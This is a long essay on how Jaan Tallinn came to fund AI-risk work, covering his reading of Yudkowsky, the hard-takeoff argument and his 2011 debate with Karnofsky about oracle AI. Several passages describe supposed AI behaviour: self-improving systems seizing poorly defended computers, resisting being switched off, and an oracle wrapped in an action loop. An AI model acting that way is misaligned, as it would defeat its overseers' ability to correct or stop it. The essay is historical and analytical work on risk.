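# How Jaan Tallinn went from Kazaa and Skype to AI risk

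## From Kazaa and Skype to a meeting with Yudkowsky in 2009

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Kazaa, a program for swapping files directly between personal computers, and Skype, which carried phone calls in a similar way. Since 2009 he has given much of his time and money to reducing existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He worries most about superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human ability across a broad range of tasks.

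He credits this concern to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI in California who, as TIME noted in 2023, never attended high school or college. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays for months in the late 2000s, wrote to him, and met him in 2009. He has told the story ever since in interviews, talks and articles, and his accounts differ slightly.

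Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, where few people had access to a computer. A schoolmate's parent picked him as one of the bright pupils to introduce to computing in the evenings. He wrote his first program at 14, he told Technologist in *Life after Skype*. In 1989 he and a couple of classmates made a simple action game and sold it in Sweden for about $5,000, a fortune while the rouble was collapsing. They spent the next decade making games as Bluemoon Interactive. During that time he also took a physics degree at the University of Tartu. According to the Faraday Institute, his thesis was on crossing interstellar distances through warps in space-time.

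After graphics cards arrived, games came to depend more on storytelling and less on clever code, so the group, whose strength was code, turned to internet programming. That work led them to Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, the entrepreneurs with whom they built Kazaa and then Skype. eBay bought Skype in September 2005, two years after its launch. Tallinn told the online magazine Edge in 2015 that he had sold his shares in that sale.

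### Founding engineer or co-founder

Interviewers tend to overstate Tallinn's role in Kazaa and Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him a co-founder of both. Labenz, in the 2023 podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, said that Tallinn had "created Kazaa". Danaylov (2016), in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity*, called him a "co-founder" in the headline and a "founding engineer" in the biography on the same page.

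Tallinn describes his own role more narrowly. In his May 2012 curriculum vitae, on the website of the University of Tartu's foundation (Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus, *Jaan Tallinn*, 2012), he lists himself as a senior software developer at Kazaa in 2000 and 2001, responsible for "partly designing and implementing" the peer-to-peer network, and in the same post in 2002 at Joltid, Zennström and Friis's company. He gives his Skype title as "founding engineer", in charge of the overall architecture and of major components of the core library that the program used on every platform. Talking to Edge, he called Zennström and Friis the "main founders" and said that "myself and the founders" had sold to eBay, as if he were not a founder himself.

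The grander title has some basis, though. Skype began in late 2002 as a project inside Joltid, and the first plan was to let people share Wi-Fi connections (the name is short for "sky peer"). The team wanted to add an existing internet-phone program to give people a reason to join, but none of the ones they tried worked properly behind firewalls. The newest standard also needed a provider to set the user up on a server, as email does, and providers had no such servers yet. So the team wrote their own phone program, which did not depend on providers, and eventually dropped the Wi-Fi idea. Joltid spun the project off as a separate company after a few months, and seven people received founding shares. Tallinn was presumably one of them, since he had shares to sell in 2005.

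Tallinn kept working at Skype for years after the sale, and he told Edge there was "no sharp point" at which he left. His role shrank most in 2009, when Skype's founders fought a lawsuit over technology licences against the private equity investors who had bought into the company. Tallinn ended up on the opposite side from Skype and could not do his normal work there. When he returned half a year later, the company had moved on, and he gradually left. His 2012 curriculum vitae still lists Skype as a current job. Several retellings date events by his time at Skype, including his own account to Labenz that he discovered Yudkowsky at "the end of my Skype career", but his gradual departure makes that date imprecise.

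### A year of reading

The fullest account of how Tallinn found Yudkowsky's writing is in Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (Winter 2018). In 2007 Tallinn had money from his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when he came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than human ones appear and the future stops being predictable. The essay mixed computer code, quantum physics and quotations from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One passage counts down through the history of life, from the first self-copying molecule to *Homo sapiens*, the printing press and the computer, and ends: "In less than thirty years, it will end." Popular Science takes "it" to be human civilisation, with superintelligence as the cause.

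By then the essay was about ten years old. Yudkowsky wrote that the computer was invented "fifty years ago", which dates the passage to the mid-1990s. He was a teenager at the time and looked forward to superintelligence. In 2023, TIME said he had been giving warnings for "more than two decades", which would mean he started around 2000. The essay was therefore probably closer to a welcome than a warning, although its line about thirty years sounds ominous now. It could have interested Tallinn without containing the argument that later alarmed him.

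Tallinn gave a different source for that argument at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. He said his main realisation had been recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each version is better at making the next. He said he had read about it on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

The blog was hard for a newcomer to follow. Yudkowsky's posts were mixed with Hanson's in what seemed to Tallinn like random order, and long comment threads followed them. Yudkowsky also liked to include what Tallinn calls "cryptic links", which gave no hint of where they led. According to Popular Science, he had written more than 1,000 articles and posts.

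Tallinn wrote a program that scraped all of Yudkowsky's writings and put them in chronological order, so that later posts made sense in light of earlier ones. It annotated every link so that he could tell whether to click, and kept the comments under each post only up to the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Tallinn described these features in April 2026 on *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an episode of physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. According to Popular Science, the program also formatted the result for his iPhone, and he then spent most of a year reading.

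Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, so Tallinn almost certainly wasn't reading on one before the second half of that year.

Tallinn had little reason to be alarmed by the AI of the time. Its successes were "narrow" systems, each good at one thing, such as playing chess, recognising speech or cleaning a kitchen floor. Nobody knew how to build the machines described in the argument he was judging. IBM's Watson had yet to win at *Jeopardy!*, and as Labenz remarked to him in 2023, the deep learning boom had hardly begun when he met Yudkowsky.

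### The email and the meeting in Millbrae

According to Popular Science, Tallinn wrote to Yudkowsky after finishing the last of the essays. On Hsu's podcast, Tallinn said he had kept reading until he concluded that "this man can write faster than I can read", and then sent a cold email. The accounts differ on whether he had caught up, but they may describe the same week, since Yudkowsky was still adding posts.

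Tallinn's email began, "i'm jaan, one of the founding engineers of skype." He agreed with Yudkowsky that preparing for an AI more intelligent than people was among humanity's top tasks, and said he wanted to help.

The lower case is one of the few details that a separate document supports. In May 2011 Tallinn discussed SIAI with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and they published an edited record of their call and the emails that followed. In the correspondence, Tallinn starts his sentences without capital letters and signs off "- jaan" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*).

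Soon after the first email, Tallinn flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings and met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae. They talked for four hours. Tallinn told Labenz that he had used the time to "poke at his arguments" and had found no holes. Yudkowsky told Popular Science that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he called very rare. Afterwards Tallinn wrote SIAI a cheque for $5,000.

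Tallinn had already agreed with Yudkowsky's central claim and offered to help in his email before they met. The reading had persuaded him. This makes it hard to accept as it stands the common story that he was converted over lunch, which Tallinn has encouraged, saying in 2026 that after the meeting "I was sold". He seems instead to have used the four hours in Millbrae to test Yudkowsky, give himself a last chance to back out, and decide whether to act.

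### The retellings side by side

The table sets out what Tallinn, or a reporter who interviewed him, has put on record about the two events.

| Year | Source | Finding the writings | Meeting Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn | No date; SIAI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention | Not mentioned |
| 2015 | Edge | During the Skype lawsuit of 2009 | 2009 |
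| 2018 | Effective altruism conference, San Francisco | No date; read on *Overcoming Bias* | Not mentioned |
| 2018 | Popular Science | 2007, after selling his Skype shares; "Staring into the Singularity" | Nine years before the 2018 interview |
| 2023 | Labenz | At the end of his Skype career | "Almost exactly 14 years ago" |
| 2026 | Hsu | 2008, "or was it even 2007", while still at Skype | 2009 |

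All four accounts that date the meeting place it in 2009. Two name the year, and the other two give intervals that imply it. Tallinn told Labenz that the meeting had happened "almost exactly" fourteen years earlier. They spoke soon after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published its March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, which puts the meeting in the spring of 2009.

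The dates given for the discovery span three years, and the Edge version is the one to reject. If Tallinn met Yudkowsky in the spring of 2009 after reading for most of a year, he must have started by the middle of 2008, too early for a lawsuit in 2009 to have been the occasion. He had just told Edge that his work at Skype fell away with that lawsuit, and he may have used it as a convenient date when explaining why he had time to read.

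That leaves 2007 and 2008, which are easier to reconcile. In Popular Science's account, Tallinn found the essay in 2007, read for the better part of a year and had the meeting "soon after" the email, which would put the meeting in 2008, some months too early. Most of that gap disappears if he found the essay late in 2007 and kept reading through 2008. This timing also fits the iPhone detail and Tallinn's own hesitation between the two years when he talked to Hsu. It is consistent with his being "still at Skype" too, because he sold his shares in 2005 but kept his job.

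The retellings also differ on what he read first. Only Popular Science mentions "Staring into the Singularity". When Tallinn himself names a source, as he did in 2018 and 2026, he names *Overcoming Bias*. He may well have found the old essay, looked up its author and arrived at the blog, which is roughly how the magazine tells it. But readers who know only the magazine's version could think that the 1990s essay frightened him, when by his own account it was a long series of blog posts from about 2007 and 2008.

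Other people's summaries are less reliable than any of Tallinn's own accounts. Danaylov wrote in 2016 that Tallinn had been an "evangelist" on existential risk for ten years. That would mean he started in 2006, but by all his own accounts he had not yet read Yudkowsky then. Labenz, introducing Tallinn as a guest, dated the reading to "circa 2009" and so confused it with their meeting that year.

Kahn made the serious error when he wrote in *Fortune* that an early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, "first ignited" Tallinn's concern. Tallinn's concern came first. He told Hsu that he had known Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, since about 2011, two years after the Millbrae meeting. He told Labenz that he had invested in such companies because he already thought they might be building something dangerous and wanted a voice inside them. In the May 2011 record,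 the oldest of these documents, he names SIAI as the group that first showed him the problem. He and Karnofsky both edited that text only two years after the events.

Outside sources confirm some parts of the story much better than others. Yudkowsky vouches for the meeting and for how well Tallinn understood the ideas. The quoted email shows how Tallinn approached Yudkowsky and what he already believed. Popular Science reports the café and the four hours but doesn't say which man supplied those details. Tallinn is the only source for the scraping program, the months of reading and the year it all began. His descriptions of the program are at least consistent. The magazine's short version and the longer one he gave eight years later both include the scraping and the chronological order, and each adds features that the other leaves out.

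All of these sources are in English, so the comparison is based on what Tallinn has told foreign audiences. He may have given Estonian reporters a fuller or different account, particularly of his last years at Skype, where many of his colleagues were also Estonian.

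## The argument that persuaded him and his defence of it in 2011

The argument Tallinn found on *Overcoming Bias* was more than forty years old. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces it to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British mathematician. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

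Good's reasoning leaves the speed open, since each generation of machines might take decades to design. Yudkowsky argued that the process would be fast. He made his case in posts in December 2008, during a long debate with Hanson on their blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Tallinn hasn't said which posts convinced him. If he was reading through 2008, these appeared near the end of that year, a few months before the meeting in Millbrae.

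Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to write a chess program. The AI writes it and is no cleverer afterwards. But if the AI is asked to improve the method it uses to store and retrieve memories, it can install the new method in its own code and tackle the next problem with a better memory. People have improved their tools and their science, but they have never been able to rewrite their brains this way.

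He compared the difference to two ways of holding a bond. An owner who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total after time t is y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment. An owner who reinvests it earns interest on the interest, so growth depends on the amount already there, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky added that nobody could really solve equations like these to describe a self-improving AI.

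Compound growth alone doesn't imply a hard takeoff, a rise to superintelligence so fast that people have no time to react. Yudkowsky expected one because he thought self-improvement would either stall or run away. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, can make itself faster only once. A nuclear pile dies down if each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron, and explodes if each releases slightly more. For an AI to improve at a pace people could follow, each gain would have to make the next one harder by just the right amount, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. He also expected an improving AI to find sudden windfalls, such as poorly defended computers on the internet that it could take over. He thought the takeoff would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

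Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which no small team can supply alone.

In the comments under *Hard Takeoff*, one of the December posts, a reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff if he couldn't predict the curve. Yudkowsky answered that one can judge a target to be small without knowing where the arrow will land, and that the range of speeds people could keep up with is small. The second reader made the good point in reply that people would do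 the early work on any AI, so its progress would begin at a human pace. Yudkowsky still described the subject as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

Tallinn feared a hard takeoff because programmers normally release something imperfect and repair it later, and a hard takeoff would rule that out. He wrote in 2011 that such takeoffs are "one-way transitions that we can't course-correct nor reverse". At the 2018 conference in San Francisco, he described the accident he had in mind, in which a laboratory is training a system to get better at learning, the system starts improving its own learning, and the staff find they can no longer turn it off.

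### Looking for bugs

Tallinn told the same audience that he judges an argument by looking for a bug. If he finds none, he says, "Okay, here's some probability mass for you." He said years of programming had taught him what a fully specified thought looks like, so he could tell whether people were relying on metaphors or describing something a machine could follow. He had applied this test to the "weird people" at SIAI.

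He had made a similar point to Edge in 2015. Metaphors are quick and easy, but he thought people had to reason from first principles about events that have never happened. His model for this kind of reasoning was LA-602, a Manhattan Project report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

He apparently asked other people to look for flaws in the argument too. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011) on a GiveWell interview with SIAI that February, SIAI's staff said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. They said this while citing him as one of their two most impressive supporters, and they didn't mention whom he had asked.

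A test like this can refute an argument by finding one broken step, but passing it establishes much less. Tallinn himself described being sure of a program, pressing F5 to run it and seeing it fail, then fixing the mistake and seeing it fail again. Programmers find many of their bugs only by running the code, and nobody can run an argument about the first superintelligence. LA-602 at least used equations that physicists could calculate with. An argument can also be free of internal mistakes but rest on a false premise, for example about how quickly the gains from self-improvement shrink. Nor can the method determine whether "some probability" means 1% or 50%.

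Karnofsky saw another weakness, telling SIAI that he too had heard few conclusive answers to its arguments, but that this could be because the people best able to answer were ignoring them.

### The call with Karnofsky and Amodei

That interview led Karnofsky to Tallinn. Karnofsky already accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, but he doubted that SIAI's work would help. He also refused to support a project merely because multiplying a tiny chance of success by enormous stakes gives a large number. Philosophers call that reasoning "Pascal's mugging", and SIAI's staff rejected it too. So it mattered how large Tallinn thought the danger was.

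They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, an AI company in which Tallinn invested. The published text of the call is an edited paraphrase, so it may not give their exact words. The emails that follow, from 12 May to 24 June, are a better record of how each man argued.

Karnofsky first objected that SIAI had started too early. He compared designing safety tools for AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought that by the time anyone could build an AGI, people working with computers would probably understand intelligence much better and would quickly redo SIAI's work. Amodei added that companies such as Google or Facebook might change everyone's idea of what intelligent systems are. Tallinn expected little from such companies, except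 possibly Google, and more from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

He agreed that SIAI's work might prove irrelevant. But he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and said this gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the timing isn't ideal. He also put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits. In June he gave AGI itself at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound unreasonable.

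Two people who met Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer reported similar views. The philosopher Huw Price described sharing a taxi with him in a January 2013 column for the *New York Times*. A copy is on the website of CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Price had by then founded with Tallinn and Martin Rees. Price wrote that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in countries like Britain, so the comparison fits "double digits" and suggests a figure well above 10%. A physicist who heard Tallinn speak at a conference there reported in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011), that Tallinn had "no doubt" people would create a superior AI in the near future. That is much stronger than "at least 10%" in twenty years. The physicist may have overstated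 his view, or Tallinn may have spoken more carefully to a charity evaluator than to physicists.

None of these documents shows how he reached his figures. He offered to spend a day with Karnofsky going through the evidence behind their estimates, but the published exchange doesn't include such a discussion.

Tallinn also said that working on AI safety felt like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed far too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and "maybe the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" were the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky said they knew so little about bombs that their notes would be no use to a bomb squad. Tallinn replied that intelligence is obviously explosive, given what human intelligence had done to the planet in 100,000 years, so the burden of proof lay with those who thought SIAI's work could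 not be useful. This is a reason to think there is a bomb, but it doesn't answer Amodei's worry that the wrong kind of help could make things worse. Tallinn's advice that "we should be doing everything we can" is bad if some of those things are dangerous.

### What he could vouch for at SIAI

Karnofsky also wanted some sign that SIAI's team was good. He saw no patents or commercial products and only a few publications, which were in philosophy. He thought that if its people had rare insights into intelligence, they should be able to use some of those insights to improve speech recognition or translation. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. He said that, as a longtime programmer, he could vouch that SIAI's people were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems.

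Asked whether SIAI had produced useful papers or tools, Tallinn said first that his knowledge of its research output was limited. He said its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals are safe for humanity. The AI developers Tallinn talked to often didn't know about the problem, and when they did, he could often trace their awareness to SIAI. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, as telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right.

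But when Karnofsky asked whether awareness or tools were worth more, Tallinn said tools were "clearly" more valuable. For example, he wanted SIAI to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave abnormally. So he had praised SIAI for the work he considered less valuable, and it had not yet done most of the work he wanted from it. Even in the last week of the correspondence, he wrote that he was not familiar with everything SIAI was doing.

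In an online discussion of the exchange, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a reader concluded that if identifying the problem was 99% of SIAI's value, SIAI had already delivered that 99%. Tallinn's defence was a good reason to be grateful to SIAI but a weaker reason to expect its next piece of research to help.

### Could an oracle be safe?

Most of the emails are about oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions or makes predictions. Karnofsky asked why, if programmers could build a computer that worked out the consequences of different actions, they would not have it report those consequences rather than act on them. Tallinn said the calculation itself might be dangerous. For example, a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to get its answer. He added that side effects would be especially hard to prevent if the system could rewrite its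 own code. Karnofsky replied that this added yet another assumption to SIAI's case.

Two days after the call he offered an analogy. Once people worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers overtook them almost overnight, without rewriting themselves. Prediction might go the same way. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and wrote the next day that he had the answer. He saw three possibilities:

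- The oracle can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then no more powerful than its creators, and there is no takeoff.
- It can predict them better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. This is the hard takeoff Yudkowsky described.
- It could improve itself but doesn't, because its makers have built in protections. This is unstable, since anyone could connect a simple "master" program that keeps asking the oracle how to reach some goal and carries out the answers. Tallinn's example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

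The first item is too hasty because, as Karnofsky pointed out later in May, a machine could be far better than people at designing weapons or curing diseases and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction. Karnofsky started, though, with the protections in the third item. His oracle needed none, because it was a two-step program that made a prediction and printed it. Tallinn admitted that his wording had been unclear and changed it, so that the oracle refrained "for whatever reason". He also conceded that someone could use such a machine to take over the world without any self-improvement, and that by then SIAI's research "would probably not help much". He argued that the research could still help earlier, by making it more likely that someone built a safe AI first.

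Karnofsky called his machine the "Google Maps AGI", because Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. On 18 May he wrote the idea out as a short program that took a goal from the user, went through a list of possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, scored the outcomes against the goal and reported the best action. Only the prediction step needed abilities that neither people nor computers already had. He asked which part of the program was dangerous.

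Tallinn likes arguments of this kind, with actual code to inspect, and he picked out the prediction step. But he never showed how it would do harm. He asked what the machine would do with a very hard question, such as the open problem of whether P equals NP, when all its subsystems were working towards an answer and it might model physics better than its makers. He later called the prediction step "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. Karnofsky answered that people constantly imagine the results of an action without performing it, and that he saw no reason why a fixed calculation on fixed data should interfere with the world.

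Readers of the exchange raised better objections than Tallinn did. One wrote that no computer could go through every possible action, so a useful oracle would have to search for good designs, and its makers would have to specify what counted as good. The same reader argued that an oracle that predicts the effects of giving each possible answer, then gives the one with the best effects, is choosing actions like any other agent. Karnofsky's program avoids this problem only if it ignores the effects of its own reports, and he didn't specify in his sketch whether it does.

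Tallinn's argument was stronger when he turned to the machine's future owners. They could make it act on its own by adding a simple loop around the predictor. With rivals running similar machines, they would be under pressure not to let theirs sit idle while it waited for a human. They would also want it to help them program. Software teams are always short of good programmers, he wrote, and he thought a team would use early versions of an AGI to build later ones, much as programmers use compilers to compile compilers.

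Karnofsky thought an owner would have better uses for the machine. A greedy owner would ask for superweapons first, and would be afraid to let the machine modify itself beyond recognition. He and Tallinn both considered the Google Maps AGI extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, but disagreed about whether SIAI's research would make any difference.

Tallinn had suspected that Karnofsky's machine was either a narrow AI with some crucial weakness or a full AGI that only looked safe. On 21 June he wrote "i stand corrected" and agreed to treat it as a full AGI, able to program better than the best human teams. He then argued that it could surely improve on human thinking, which evolution produced recently and shaped for the survival of genes. Karnofsky thought there was a substantial probability either way. The next day Tallinn granted that the Google Maps AGI was possible, "just like an asteroid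 strike is".

But he thought Karnofsky's view required far more than such an oracle being possible. On 24 June he restated that view as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be an oracle of this kind, AND that it would have no side effects, AND that nobody would use it to build another sort of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10% because of the "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence.

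The arithmetic supports him if the three conditions are independent. Each then needs a probability of about 99.7% for all of them to hold with 99% confidence, and at 80% each the combined probability falls to 51%. But they probably aren't independent. A team careful enough to build an oracle first is also more likely to keep it as one, so the combined probability is higher than multiplication suggests.

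Karnofsky answered that this wasn't quite his position. He thought it most likely that narrow AI, alone or in human hands, would make SIAI's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that their whole framework was wrong and the conversation would "seem silly in 50 years". He considered the oracle less likely than either, so Tallinn's 1% didn't affect most of his argument. Karnofsky also applied the objection about ANDs to SIAI, saying that its work would be useful only if a long list of questionable things were true as well.

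He concluded that they disagreed about philosophy and how people would behave, and hardly at all about computer science. Tallinn didn't think that diagnosis was worth pursuing, since they had found a concrete disagreement about the probability of one scenario that was enough to explain why they valued SIAI so differently. He suggested that if they ever resumed the discussion, they should list the arguments for and against each part of the oracle scenario and see how far each one moved the estimate.

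## Funding the Singularity Institute and founding CSER and FLI

Tallinn was already one of SIAI's major donors when he defended it to Karnofsky in 2011. He had started with the $5,000 cheque after the meeting in Millbrae, and by late 2018 he had given the institute more than $600,000, according to Popular Science. The foundation of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had given it $1.6 million.

By then Tallinn was funding 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would work. He gave more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford that he called "the most interesting place in the universe". One of its researchers, Stuart Armstrong, studied ways to confine an AI, switch it off or restrict it to answering questions. Tallinn was therefore helping to fund research on the last of these, known as oracle AI, which he had told Karnofsky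 was very unlikely to keep people safe.

Tallinn told Labenz that he had sent "some money", but that it was more important to present the arguments to people who wanted "some brand behind the person" making them. Yudkowsky had no degree and worked at a small nonprofit, whereas Tallinn had helped build a program that most of his listeners had probably used. He told Edge in 2015 that he took in the arguments, repackaged them in his own words and used his "street credibility" to get talks and meetings. He chose this cause because he wanted to work where his own effort would add the most. He didn't think he could make much difference to inequality or global warming, but very few people were working on existential risk.

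Tallinn adapted the argument about AI risk to his listeners by asking them whether they could program and whether they had children. He could talk to programmers about AI as a computer program. For people who couldn't program, he used metaphors, which he admitted were imprecise. If parents suggested that humanity perhaps didn't deserve to survive, he could point out that humanity included their children.

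### A talk and a taxi ride in Copenhagen

On 30 August 2011 Tallinn spoke in Copenhagen at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on the foundations of physics. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote about the talk on her blog the next day, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans*. She thought AI would take much longer to arrive than Tallinn expected, because a machine would have to run as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also thought an intelligent species would know better than to destroy life without a reason. She didn't see why it should bother her if a more intelligent species replaced people, so long as nobody suffered in the transition. She admitted she wasn't taking the subject very seriously.

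Her readers took it more seriously. One explained in the comments that an AI built to run a paperclip factory might take the Earth apart for material without any ill will, because its goals gave no value to human life. Hossenfelder answered that any intelligent machine would see the benefits of diversity. She told another reader that Tallinn was "raising a good point", but it didn't worry her much. Tallinn hadn't persuaded Hossenfelder, a physicist who said she knew little about AI, but he had got her to discuss the argument in public.

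His taxi ride with Price had a larger effect. Price's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) places the ride "in Copenhagen the summer before last", which means the summer of 2011. Price doesn't mention a conference, and the Berggruen Institute's short profile, *Huw Price*, calls the meeting a chance encounter. But Price was a likely guest at the FQXi conference, since he had directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney and written a book on the direction of time. The two men lived far apart but were both in Copenhagen that summer, so they very probably shared the taxi while there for the conference.

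If it did, it probably came before the talk. Price says the subject came up because he asked Tallinn what he was working on, which he would hardly have needed to ask after hearing him speak.

### What persuaded Price

Tallinn told Labenz that he had "convinced" Price that these topics were important, and Price's essay largely supports this. Price had known about I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion for some time, but he had never met anyone so worried about it, least of all a software engineer with "their feet so firmly on the ground". He began to act on the idea only after meeting Tallinn.

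However, he wrote that he hadn't yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic about the danger as Tallinn was in the taxi. He added that Tallinn claimed not to be always that pessimistic, so Tallinn may have made the comparison with heart disease and cancer on one of his gloomier days.

Price made his own case in three steps. Human intelligence is a product of biological accidents and limits, such as the energy a brain can use and the width of the birth canal. It also makes people who they are and allows them to dominate other species. Technology will probably overcome those biological limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with similar abilities. Price saw no good grounds for confidence that people would come through such a change in reasonable shape. His argument doesn't require recursive self-improvement or a hard takeoff, so it was more modest than the one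 that had alarmed Tallinn.

He challenged people who thought machines would never match human intelligence. He asked them whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does, and what biology did at the next stage that no machine could do. This is a good reply to anyone who says such machines are impossible, but it gives no reason to expect them soon.

In a later interview with Richard Sergay for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price roughly estimated the existential risk this century at between zero and 10%, both for AI and for synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He said he based most of his estimate on talking to people who knew a lot more than he did.

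That dependence on other people is a weakness in Tallinn's strategy. His work on file sharing and internet calls showed practical skill with computers but gave him no special knowledge of when anyone would build an AGI or how it would behave. If Price worried because Tallinn did, and others then worried because a Cambridge professor did, the number of worried people could grow without any new evidence.

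### The "intelligence stairway" lectures

Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge on 1 February 2012 for the university's Centre for Science and Policy, and another at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver on 16 February. Both were about a model he called the "intelligence stairway", in which something on each step controls the Earth's future until its own creation takes over. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) is a report on the Cambridge lecture written for its hosts.

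The stairway starts about four billion years ago with molecules that copied themselves, from which evolution eventually produced humans. Human technology then began to change the planet faster than evolution could, and Tallinn expected it to produce an AGI, which would set off an intelligence explosion and take control of the future away from people. His Vancouver abstract, *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (Tallinn, 2012), describes the whole sequence as one of increasing power to optimise. Evolution optimises for the fitness of things that copy themselves, and humans took over because they were better optimisers. Tallinn asks whether computers smarter than their creators could take over from humans in the same way.

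The top step of Tallinn's stairway was a sudden ecological catastrophe, which at least one listener couldn't follow. John Naughton, a technology columnist, described the Cambridge lecture on his blog Memex in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?*. He wondered whether Tallinn meant that machines would be unconcerned about global warming because they could survive it. His guess was probably close, since a machine doesn't need the air and temperatures that people need. Tallinn's argument doesn't require an AGI to be self-aware, though Loveless wrote that it would be. Tallinn told Popular Science in 2018 that nobody would call a thermostat conscious, yet one that keeps a room at minus 30 degrees is a serious problem for anyone inside.

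Naughton had expected a talk about internet calls. Tallinn, "a big name in these circles", filled the room, but Naughton began to wonder whether he had "ventured into philosophical territory without even a rudimentary map". One audience member thought Tallinn made far too much of chess programs and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another suggested that researchers need only make sure computers never learn to understand context.

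Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy objected that an advanced AI would find better resources on the gas giants than on Earth and would have no reason to hurry. This isn't very reassuring, because the AI would have to start with Earth's resources, and it would have a reason to hurry if people could still switch it off. Madhavapeddy was more worried that a computer virus might accidentally set off a dangerous physical system, and he called AGI an "unfortunate distraction" from that. Tallinn's stairway had no dates or probabilities, so it couldn't be used to decide which problem was more urgent.

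According to Loveless, Tallinn argued only that the probability was above zero and therefore deserved attention. Nine months earlier, he had told Karnofsky it was in double digits. "Above zero" is easier for an audience to accept, but it is a much weaker reason to spend money, and Karnofsky had refused to support a project on that kind of reasoning.

Naughton left "entertained but unconvinced". Even so, he asked why people worried about biotechnology getting out of control but not about the 300 or so researchers working on AGI. Tallinn wanted people to ask that question. He thought an AGI was most likely to appear by accident, from a bug in an AI program, and hoped for a policy to guard against such accidents.

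The Vancouver abstract gives two ways to avoid the catastrophe. Developers could build Friendly AI, as SIAI proposed, or keep AI systems to narrow domains and follow a "practical safety protocol" so that nobody produced an AGI by accident. Eight months after defending SIAI's research to Karnofsky, Tallinn recommended the second plan, which didn't depend on that research, and called the restriction to narrow domains more pragmatic.

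### CSER and the "gateway drugs"

Price was about to take up a professorship in Cambridge when he shared the taxi with Tallinn. He already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist there who was then master of Trinity College and had been president of the Royal Society. Rees had been warning that technology, mainly biotechnology, might threaten human survival. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

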